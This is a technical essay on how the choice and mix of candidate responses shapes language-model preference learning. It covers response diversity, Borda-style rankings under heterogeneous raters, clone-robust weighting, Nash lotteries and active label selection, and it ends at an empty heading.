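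These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar responses score when they express different ideas. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request.

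The responses were still concentrated on a few ideas. In the data that Jiang's team shared, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot to test whether people also favour rivers, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang and colleagues compared models with people directly. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples designed to be nationally representative. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four short responses.

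Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from an emphasis on religion, family and authority (*traditional* values) to one on reason and individual autonomy (*secular-rational* values). The second runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security (*survival* values) to one on tolerance, autonomy and participation in decisions (*self-expression* values).

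The researchers had the language model Llama-3.3-70B write responses reflecting different positions on a dimension. They selected one response for each end and one balanced response, and added the model's default answer as a fourth option. They scored a traditional or survival choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. These averages varied widely among people in each country but little between the five countries.

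Next, 21 language models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced response. In English, almost all of the models' averages were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers report that the models matched only 41% of human preferences, meaning the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each dimension. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

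This calculation leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected from random choice. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave one side two of the four responses. The exclusion is reasonable, but it also removes the best evidence that many people like what models already write. With the default choices included, people's scores shift towards self-expression but remain balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

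The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions. About three choices per dimension remain after the default choices are removed, and an average of three choices varies a lot by chance. If the lowest models scored exactly 0.5 on both dimensions, people who picked at random among the three selected responses would "match" the models about 40% of the time. The models' averages covered all the prompts, so chance affected them much less.

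The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much people's values differ. Better evidence comes from Community Alignment, a dataset the same team collected later, in which the median rater made 67 comparisons instead of 20. In that dataset, Movva and colleagues found that how much raters liked cultural or spiritual reflections varied with their political orientation far more than chance would explain.

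### Generating candidates together

The researchers also measured how often a set of four candidates included at least one response expressing a given value. This figure is more useful for designing a dataset and does not depend on the survey averages. With independent sampling, 15% of sets contained a response expressing traditional values and 30% contained one expressing survival values, averaged across models. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in many ways.

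If every response independently had the same chance of being traditional, finding at least one in 15% of four-response sets would imply a chance of about 4% per response, since $1-0.96^4\approx0.15$. At that rate, a developer would need 23 independent responses per prompt to get a traditional one in 60% of sets.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four responses. They used *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. They told the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and to mark where each response begins. The model writes all four in a single output, so it can make each one differ from those before it. Coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named none of the values.

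For example, when given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o wrote four independent replies that all began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question. When it wrote four replies together, one offered company, another asked what was stopping the user from starting the task, and another said that life isn't all about productivity.

The model would rarely write some of these replies by default, so comparing them is less useful for scoring its normal output. But the comparisons give the developer information about responses the model could learn to give.

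### Testing whether training recovers the preference

To test whether more varied candidates help a model learn, Zhang and colleagues built three training sets from PRISM's opening prompts. One used responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated independently, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the last used sets of four responses that Llama generated together. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the response closest to one particular value, so the researchers knew which preference the model should learn.

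They trained two Llama models on each set and had the same GPT-4o judge compare the trained models with the originals. A win rate of 50% means training produced no shift towards the value. The table shows results for the smaller model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate the chosen responses, and then DPO.

| Value to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
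|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 models helped with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for four different responses. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning alone, putting ten chosen responses in the model's prompt, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Candidates written together gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. But some gains were small. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the win rate for secular-rational values reached only 55% to 57%.

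The reinforcement learning results are harder to compare because in several cases the researchers used a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when training on the independent candidates. The stronger penalty was meant to stop the models from collapsing into refusals, but it also limited how much they could learn. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty.

The experiment tests whether a known preference can pass through the candidate responses into the trained model, so using one AI judge to label the data and grade the results is less of a flaw than it may seem. The judge's preference need not be exactly right for this test. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, the judge was 86% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78% accurate on the survival dimension. But the experiment does not show that people with traditional values would like the trained model's answers.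 Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two dimensions, so their evidence that ordinary sampling misses important preferences is stronger than their evidence that the new method captures preferences in general.

The team then used the method to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how raters disagree. The median rater completed 26 conversations, enough to study one person's preferences across many topics.

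The choice of prompts limits even this dataset. Raters wrote some of the prompts themselves, but a language model drafted the ready-made ones under instructions to avoid subjects such as politics and emotional health. The dataset is therefore likely to include a grieving user's prompt only if a rater thought to write one.

### Finding the differences in a dataset

Zhang and colleagues looked for values they had chosen in advance. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues developed a method that searches for differences without a list of what to look for.

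The method begins by turning each response into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives $e_\Delta=e_a-e_b$, which captures how the two responses differ. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, so the next step re-expresses them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This small neural network learns 32 features for each dataset and describes each pair using about four of them. Leaving out constant terms,

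$$z=\text{top}(We_\Delta),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=Dz$$

where "top" keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to make the reconstruction $\hat e_\Delta$ as close as possible to $e_\Delta$. Because only a few features can be active, each tends to represent one recognisable difference. A positive value means that response $a$ has more of the feature, and a negative value means that $b$ does.

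A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it if the results correlate significantly with the feature's values. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so some descriptions may match their features only weakly.

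The last step uses the raters' choices. For each feature $j$, the researchers fit

$$P(c=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

with $c$ again for the choice and $\ell_\Delta$ for the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ describes how strongly the feature is associated with winning among responses of similar length. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

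Only the last step, the regression, needs labels. The earlier steps identify the dataset's *measurable preferences*, the ways its paired responses differ, and the regression then identifies the *expressed preferences*, the differences that predict what raters chose. A developer could therefore generate a trial batch of candidates, check how they differ, and change the sampling method before paying any raters.

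The features capture only part of what matters to raters. On average, they achieve 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting choices, ranging from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The analysis also excluded non-English conversations and questions with objectively correct answers. With only 32 features per dataset, the method may also miss differences that matter a great deal in a few conversations, such as those about grief.

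### What three datasets measure and express

PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to talk to the model about something related to their values, but offered them different kinds of responses to compare. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from many models and differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses are more consistent in style but differ in content. For example, one might recommend luxury options and another budget options.

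| Dataset | Feature of the response | Pairs where it appears | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | 23% | +44 |
| | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| | No personal opinion on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | 20% | +17 |
| | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | 27% | −25 |
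| | Emphasis on sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| | Paragraphs instead of lists | 16% | −48 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | 45% | +19 |
| | Cautious, noncommittal framing | 22% | −21 |
| | No sexual or intimate roleplay | 9% | −14 |

PRISM's results include no feature for sustainability. Its raters may have cared about sustainability as much as anyone, but the responses they compared did not differ on it often enough for the method to find such a feature. Similarly, Community Alignment has no feature for refusals, so it provides little evidence about when people think a chatbot should refuse.

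The same feature of a response can have opposite effects on people's preferences in different datasets. Movva and colleagues used an AI judge to identify the same features across datasets. An informal tone helped a response win on LMArena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of the features they compared, possibly because LMArena visitors asking for entertainment and PRISM raters discussing abortion want different things. A developer who combines the two datasets would be training on conflicting signals about tone.

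### Whose idea of diversity

The 34-point penalty for sustainability shows a weakness of asking a model for "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that responses mentioning sustainability often did so where it had little to do with the request. In one conversation, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning response suggested a black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. The researchers doubt that the raters were hostile to environmentalism, since about three quarters of those who gave a political position were in the centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

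The penalty for spiritual reflections is ambiguous for the same reason. The feature contrasts them with practical details, so a religious rater who wanted useful advice might well choose the secular response. The model's responses differed both in values and in how well they answered the question. To separate the two, a developer could ask for responses that are equally practical and differ only in outlook, then check whether they do.

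Measuring how different the texts look is not enough to show that the responses contain different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts intended to elicit more original metaphors, and the responses became more varied on several embedding-based measures. But even under the two most effective prompts, the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which was not statistically significant. They sampled each response separately, so this does not test negatively correlated sampling, but a developer using that method who measured only embeddings could also mistake more varied text for more varied ideas.

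One alternative is to let people supply the differences between responses. Before the main survey, Zhang's team ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe a better response if none of the options suited them. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach in a storytelling game. The software checks the options for similarity before showing them, and players can submit their own. The dataset contains 44,226 decisions by 8,167 users, but choosing how a story continues is quite different from choosing advice.

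Existing survey data can also be used. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns answers from a values survey covering 92 countries into synthetic preference data. This bases the range of values on what people have reported, but a survey answer about religion may not predict which travel advice someone wants. The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions explain much of the difference between countries in the original survey, but Zhang and colleagues found that they did not explain differences between countries in responses to everyday prompts.

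A developer can also compare candidate responses with what people say unprompted. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks crowd responses into claims and measures how many of them a model covers. Models covered a narrower range after a user revealed a belief. If the same happens when raters write their own prompts, the candidates may lean towards the opinions those raters have just expressed.

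### Rare views

Negatively correlated sampling deliberately overrepresents rare views among the candidates. A view that 5% of people hold might be one of the four candidates in every set. A representative group of raters would still choose it only about 5% of the time, so this does not automatically exaggerate its popularity.

Converting a choice among several responses into pairs can distort raters' preferences. Zhang and colleagues did this conversion in their DPO experiments, pairing the chosen response with each of the three rejected ones. Suppose 60% of raters want a secular reply and 40% a religious one, and they choose among two nearly identical secular replies and one religious reply. The secular raters split their votes evenly, so each secular reply gets 30%. In the resulting pairs, the religious reply beats each secular one 40 times out of 70, or 57% of the time, although it would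 lose a direct comparison by 60 to 40.

In this example, the minority view gains because the candidate responses are too similar. Offering one good response for each view would avoid this. Community Alignment is partly vulnerable to the same problem because the first turn of each conversation offers three responses that were written together, plus a default answer that may duplicate one of them.

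Raters can also reject a reply that expresses a rare view just because the model expressed it poorly. Religious raters, for example, may reject a reply full of generic piety, and the developer may conclude that nobody wants a religious reply. Asking people who hold the view to write or check some of the candidate replies would reduce this risk, but it costs far more than adding a sentence to a prompt.

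## How the mix of comparisons changes the learned ranking

The learned ranking also depends on how often each kind of response appears and what it is compared against. Even with unlimited labels from honest raters, two different mixes of the same responses can produce opposite rankings. This happens because raters disagree, but the reward model gives each response a single score to represent all raters' preferences.

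### One set of scores for two groups

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which two equally common groups of raters score three responses differently. The example doesn't specify what the responses say, so suppose a user has asked for comments on a poem, and the responses are a critique, praise and a mixed review.

| | Critique | Praise | Mixed review |
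|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who want criticism | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Raters who want encouragement | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Every rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with her own group's scores. Those who want criticism choose the critique over praise with probability $\sigma(6-1)=0.993$, and those who want encouragement do so with probability $\sigma(3-9)=0.002$. For a rater picked at random, the chance is the average of the two. The other pairs work the same way:

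$$P(\text{critique}\succ\text{praise})=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(5)+\sigma(-6)\big]=0.498$$

$$P(\text{critique}\succ\text{mixed})=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(2)+\sigma(-1)\big]=0.575$$

$$P(\text{praise}\succ\text{mixed})=\tfrac12\big[\sigma(-3)+\sigma(5)\big]=0.520$$

Although each group fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, no set of three scores can produce the win rates of the two groups combined. In this model, score gaps add up, so the gap between critique and mixed review must equal the gap between critique and praise plus the gap between praise and mixed review. Those two gaps are −0.008 (a 49.8% win rate) and 0.082 (a 52.0% win rate). They sum to about 0.073, which would give the critique a 51.8% win rate over the mixed review instead of the actual 57.5%.

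The fitted scores therefore have to get some pairs wrong, and the frequency of each pair determines where the errors go. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, with unlimited data, the average training loss is

$$L=\text{constant}+\sum_{\{a,b\}} f(a,b)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(a\succ b)\,\big\|\,\hat P(a\succ b)\big)$$

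Here $f(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$, $\hat P$ is the probability that the fitted scores imply, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\hat P$ is from the true probability. Pairs that raters see more often influence the scores more. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct for the whole population, every error could be zero at once, so the frequencies would not affect the result, at least for pairs that raters had compared.

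Munos, Valko and colleagues prove the converse in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair from a distribution $\pi$ and fits the best Bradley–Terry scores. If those scores give the wrong win probability for any pair, another distribution over the same responses leads to different scores. The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting scores always reproduce each response's average win rate against $\pi$. For example, if the scores understate how often the critique beats the mixed review, the developer can show the mixed review more often. The old scores then understate the critique's average win rate too, so they are no longer the best fit.

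This dependence is separate from the problem of missing kinds of response, because both distributions contain every response. It also affects developers who train in several rounds, because each round's candidates come from a newly trained model, which changes the mix. The previous round's reward model may then no longer be the best fit, even if people's preferences are the same.

### Ranking by average wins

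The resulting order follows a simple rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, with unlimited data and uniformly random pairs, standard training ranks responses by their Borda score. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any distribution $D$ of responses:

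$$B(a)=\sum_b D(b)\,P(a\succ b)$$

A response's Borda score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn from $D$, and a response counts as having a 50% chance against itself. Suppose critiques and praise each make up a share $q$ of the responses and mixed reviews make up a share $m$. The critique's lead over praise is then

$$B(\text{critique})-B(\text{praise})=-0.0042\,q+0.0545\,m$$

Since $2q+m=1$, the critique overtakes praise when mixed reviews exceed about 3.7% of the responses.

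| Share of mixed reviews | Borda score of critique | Borda score of praise | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5005 | 0.5014 | Praise |
| 4% | 0.5020 | 0.5018 | Critique |
| One third | 0.524 | 0.507 | Critique |

Comparisons with mixed reviews help the critique in the learned ranking because raters choose it over a mixed review more often than they choose praise over one. The raters who favor praise feel strongly about it, but they already choose it over a mixed review 99% of the time, so the strength of their preference can't add many more wins.

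When the three responses have equal shares, the critique's fitted score is about 0.07 higher than the praise's. If the starting model assigns both equal probability, then under the end-point formula with $\beta=0.1$ the trained chatbot would favour the critique over praise by about 2 to 1. With the average scores instead of the fitted ones, it would favour praise by 148 to 1.

The ranking also depends on how decisive raters are. Shirali and colleagues show that if every score gap affected people's choices half as much, equal sampling would again rank praise first. Less attentive raters could therefore change which response ranks first, even if they valued the responses as before.

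These results apply beyond groups with different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which question she was answering. Combining helpfulness and harmlessness labels creates hidden context, and so does pooling raters who judge by different standards.

The Borda result assumes that the developer draws the two responses independently from the same distribution. If critiques are mostly compared with praise while mixed reviews are mostly compared with weak responses, the fitted model adjusts for the strength of the competing responses, so its ranking may differ from the order of the win rates. The ranking still depends on how often each pair is compared, but the relationship is less simple.

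### What the ranking should be

Shirali and colleagues treat the average score as the correct target, so they consider it an error to rank the critique first. They argue that because choices reveal only gaps between scores, adding a constant to all of one group's scores should not change the ranking. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores meet this requirement, and weighting everyone equally gives the average.

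An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this view. A chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot learns to omit it, most users gain slightly, but some students may not find out how they could afford college. Counting wins does not account for the size of those students' loss.

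However, the size of a Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently someone chooses, not necessarily how much they care, so a confident, decisive group would have a large influence on the average. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and someone might reasonably prefer to count votes. But it is hard to defend a rule under which the number of mixed reviews determines whether critique or praise ranks higher, especially if that number is a by-product of the model that wrote the candidates.

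The votes for critique and praise were almost tied, so a small change in the mix of comparisons was enough to reverse their order. How much this sensitivity matters in practice depends on how often real populations are split this closely.

### A test on survey questions

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They divided respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's score for every answer from the share who chose it. They used these scores to calculate the Borda ranking under equal sampling, then searched for the smallest change in sampling that would make any two answers swap places.

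Such a change existed for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change for 136 (9%). Half of the questions whose ranking could change required a shift of less than 0.23 in *total variation distance*, the share of samples that would have to move from some answers to others.

For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" ranked first, although it was only the second or third choice of each political group. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average score. Changing the sampling by 0.2 was enough to change the Borda winner.

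A shift of 0.23, which the researchers call modest, can be large. With four equally common answers, it could mean cutting one from 25% of samples to 2% and raising another to 48%. A chatbot's candidate replies can be even more lopsided. A model that gives secular replies 96% of the time is 0.46 away from an even split between secular and religious ones.

The 20% figure is the share of rankings that some change in sampling could alter, not the share that an ordinary collection process would alter. It includes any swap, even between two unpopular, nearly tied answers. The survey respondents didn't compare answers in pairs, so the pairwise results are simulated from the estimated scores. The Borda ranking also agreed with the average score for most questions, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. But the method assigns the same scores to everyone with the same political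 leaning, and dividing people more finely might reveal more disagreement.

### Near-duplicate responses

Borda's rule violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the voting-theory condition that the ranking of two options never depends on whether a third is available. This matters in practice because each rewording of the same idea counts as another opponent.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) demonstrates the problem using three simulated groups of tourists and descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food.

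| Share of tourists | Favourite topic | Second choice | Least favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

If everyone always chooses the topic they like better, romance beats art with 70% of the vote, art beats food with 70%, and food beats romance with 60%. Suppose the developer adds descriptions about restaurants, which tourists like exactly as much as descriptions of food. If the topics are sampled equally, the Borda scores change as follows.

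| Topics | Romance | Art | Food | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, art, food | 53.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% | |
| Romance, art, food, restaurants | 50.0% | 55.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Art moves into first place because it is now compared with two options it usually beats, while romance is compared with two that usually beat it. Nobody's preferences have changed, and 70% of tourists still prefer romance to art. This reversal is much more serious than the one between critique and praise, where the vote was almost tied.

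Procaccia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, which wrote the descriptions and played the tourists. They trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons with restaurants and 1,000 without. Averaged over 20 training runs, the highest-scoring topic changed from romance to art, as the arithmetic predicts.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule can also reward raters for answering dishonestly. A tourist who wants romance to rank above art could lower art's average win rate by choosing food over art, even though she prefers art to food.

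*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem minor when raters compare ordinary pairs. But the model it analyses has only two kinds of response, while the Paris example needs three. With only two, the kind that most people prefer has the higher Borda score regardless of the mix.

In their own experiment, simulated raters chose among four answers at once, one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the three similar answers split that vote, as the two secular replies did in the earlier example. Each got about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. A reward model trained on these choices learned to prefer GPT-3.5, and its accuracy on new pairs was below 50%, compared with about 70% for one trained on pairs.

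### Giving near-duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by weighting responses so that similar ones share their influence. The weight $w$ of a response is the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies the loss for each pair $(a, b)$ by $w(a)\,w(b)$. If food and restaurants share one third of the weight in the Paris example, the Borda scores return to those in the first row and romance wins again.

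They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the scores only slightly, as long as raters' preferences change gradually as responses become less similar. In the experiment with GPT-4o mini, the weighted method gave each topic about the same average score with and without the restaurant descriptions.

The method needs no extra information about raters, but it needs a measure of similarity that matches what they care about. Procaccia and colleagues used text embeddings. Two medical answers that differ only in the recommended dose could have very similar embeddings, even if one dose is safe and the other is dangerous.

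A developer must also define the space of possible responses. In the main experiment, this was a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that many points in it may not correspond to reasonable answers. Romance still ranked first when they used an alternative space closer to the observed responses.

The proof also assumes that every pair is compared many times, but most chatbot responses appear only once. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option. This would make the data less sparse, but the result would depend on how the developer grouped the responses. They also caution that the descriptions in their experiment fell into unusually distinct topics, so it does not show how often near-duplicates cause problems in real data.

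### Declaring a reference mix

A more general correction is to decide which mix of responses should count and weight the comparisons to match it. If $q$ is this reference distribution and $f(a,b)$ the observed frequency of a pair, each comparison of that pair gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{q(a)\,q(b)}{f(a,b)}$$

Reweighting should work because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, each pair's error counts in proportion to the pair's frequency. Dividing by that frequency removes the effect of the original sampling. Procaccia and colleagues use a similar method, with a reference that spreads weight evenly over the space of possible responses. None of these papers tests reweighting to a reference that a developer has chosen, so the case for it is theoretical.

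In the poem example, suppose the developer sampled mixed reviews 2% of the time but wants all three responses to count equally. A comparison involving a mixed review then needs 24.5 times the weight of one between critique and praise. Of 10,000 labels on pairs of different responses, only about 755 involve a mixed review, but they carry two thirds of the total weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 10,000 labels provide only about as much information as 1,700 equally weighted ones. Sampling from the reference mix from the start would avoid this loss.

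To use this method, a developer has to record how the candidates were generated, including those that were never shown to a rater, and make sure that every pair in the reference mix appears in the data.

A developer who reweights the comparisons must also choose a reference mix. In the poem example, praise ranks first if mixed reviews make up 2% of the reference, but critique ranks first if they make up a third. The developer might use the mix that the current chatbot produces, the mix that people would write themselves, or equal shares of each kind. Stating the choice openly doesn't remove its effect on the ranking, but it lets other people see the choice and object to it.

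### Linking labels from the same rater

No weighting of anonymous comparisons is enough to identify the response with the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues prove this with a population in which only one person in a hundred cares about the responses, but cares a hundred times as much as normal. The averages are the same as if everyone cared the normal amount, but 99% of raters choose at random, so every pair is close to 50–50 whichever response has the highest average.

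Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average score gap between two responses and $V$ the variance of that gap across raters. Then, approximately,

$$P(a\succ b)\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Standard training ignores the term with $V$, which describes how disagreement pulls the vote towards 50%. When asked again about an evenly split pair, indifferent raters repeat their choice half the time, while raters with fixed but opposite views always repeat it. Shirali and colleagues estimate this tendency to repeat a choice by training a model to jointly predict two answers from the same rater. The data need only an anonymous rater identifier and at least two labels per person. Showing raters the same pair twice would measure the tendency directly.

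In a simulation with three groups, the correction moved the trained model towards the responses with the highest average scores. It worked better when the researchers made it stronger than its theoretical value, which suggests that the approximation is rough. The approximation is least accurate when people disagree strongly. For critique and praise, the two groups' gaps are +5 and −6, which gives a variance of about 30. The method's formula gives about 4, even if the average gap is known, because it is hard to infer the size of a gap from choices that are nearly certain.

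If someone from every group labels every pair, the difference in average scores can be recovered exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. For critique and praise, the two groups agree less than 1% of the time, and 73% of those agreements favour praise. This corresponds to a gap of 1, and dividing by the number of groups, two, gives the correct difference of 0.5.

Discarding 99% of the labels is expensive, and it makes the estimate sensitive to mistakes in the few that remain. If every rater clicked the wrong button 1% of the time, the estimated gap would fall from 0.5 to about 0.15. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such data and reliably finds the average must discard every comparison on which raters disagree.

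They also tested the exact method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with three groups of artificial raters who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Compared with standard training, the method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get the labels, they kept sampling the raters' answers until all three groups agreed, which would be impractical with people.

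As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores, and relabeling the data with the averages. This uses every label but requires the developer to know which group each rater belongs to. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that, when the groups are unknown, identifying the mix of rater types requires rankings of three or more responses. This proof is similar to the earlier one on best-of-three choices.

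### Choosing a lottery instead of a winner

Munos and colleagues replace scores with a *preference model*, which predicts the chance that a random person prefers one of two responses to the other. The model can learn each pair separately, so it does not have to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and with unlimited data its predictions do not depend on how often each pair appeared.

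The next step is to find a mix of responses that no other mix can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and voting theorists call it a *maximal lottery*. For Paris, the solution is to write about romance 40% of the time, food 40% and art 20%. Each topic wins exactly half its comparisons against this mix. Adding a near-duplicate such as restaurants is harmless because it would split food's 40% between two similar descriptions and leave romance and art unchanged.

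Munos and colleagues argue that such a mix of answers reflects a divided population better than a single answer does. But each answer is chosen at random, so a tourist who wants romance will still often read about food.

A lottery also does not protect minorities when one response beats all the others. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. The medium summary beats each of the others with about 50.3% of the vote, so the lottery always selects it, even though it has the lowest average score.

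Narrow margins also make the result hard to measure. Praise beats the mixed review, and it beats the critique with 50.2% of the vote, so the lottery would always choose praise. But confirming that praise beats the critique would take about 216,000 comparisons of that pair alone. With fewer labels, the developer might conclude that the lottery should always choose the critique. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes such switches less abrupt.

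They tested the method on text summaries, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 chose summaries from the best version of their method over those from standard reinforcement learning about 60% of the time. The researchers warn that this is not a fair contest, because the two methods relied on different learned models. They also did not vary the mix of comparisons, so the experiment does not test whether their method is less sensitive to it.

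A lottery requires no rater identities or reference mix, but it requires good estimates for every pair that could affect the result, including pairs of rare responses. With limited data, the preference model will be least accurate where comparisons are scarce, so the choice of which pairs to sample still matters. Even sorting responses into only ten kinds leaves 45 different pairings to measure.

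## Choosing comparisons to save labels

Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts make 45,000 possible pairs. At a dollar per label, judging each pair once would cost $45,000, and many of the labels would add almost no information. *Active query selection* covers methods for finding the pairs whose labels will be most useful. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* puts the possible saving at 80% of annotation costs.

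Most of these methods repeat the same loop:

1. The developer collects labels for a small random batch of pairs and fits a provisional reward model.
2. A program uses the model to estimate how informative a label on each remaining pair would be.
3. Raters judge the pairs with the highest estimates.
4. The developer refits the model with the new labels and returns to step 2 until the money runs out.

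### What one label is worth

Suppose the score gap between two responses grows by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 50% share rises to 52.5%, but a 90% share rises only to 90.9%. The first change is easier to detect, even though raters' answers vary more when the pair is close. *Fisher information* measures this as the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the answers. With $p$ for the chance that a rater picks A and $\Delta$ for the gap,

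$$I=\frac{(dp/d\Delta)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

A label on a 50/50 pair therefore carries 0.25 units of information, compared with 0.09 for a 90/10 pair. It takes 278 labels to measure the gap of a 90/10 pair as precisely as 100 labels measure the gap of a 50/50 pair.

An even split is not enough, though. Two identical responses also split raters evenly, and comparing them is useless. As *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out, a good comparison also needs responses whose features differ. Write $x$ for the difference in features and $\Sigma$ for the model's current uncertainty about the weight of each feature. A common estimate of a label's value, which the Stanford course derives, is

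$$\text{gain}=\log\big(1+p(1-p)\,x^\top\Sigma x\big)$$

The term $x^\top\Sigma x$ is the variance of the model's estimate of the score gap. If this variance is 4 and the two options have equal estimated scores, the first label is worth 0.69. A label on a second pair with the same feature difference is worth 0.41, and on a third 0.29, because each label reduces the remaining uncertainty. This decline stops a program from filling a batch with near-copies of the best pair.

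### Several unknowns at once

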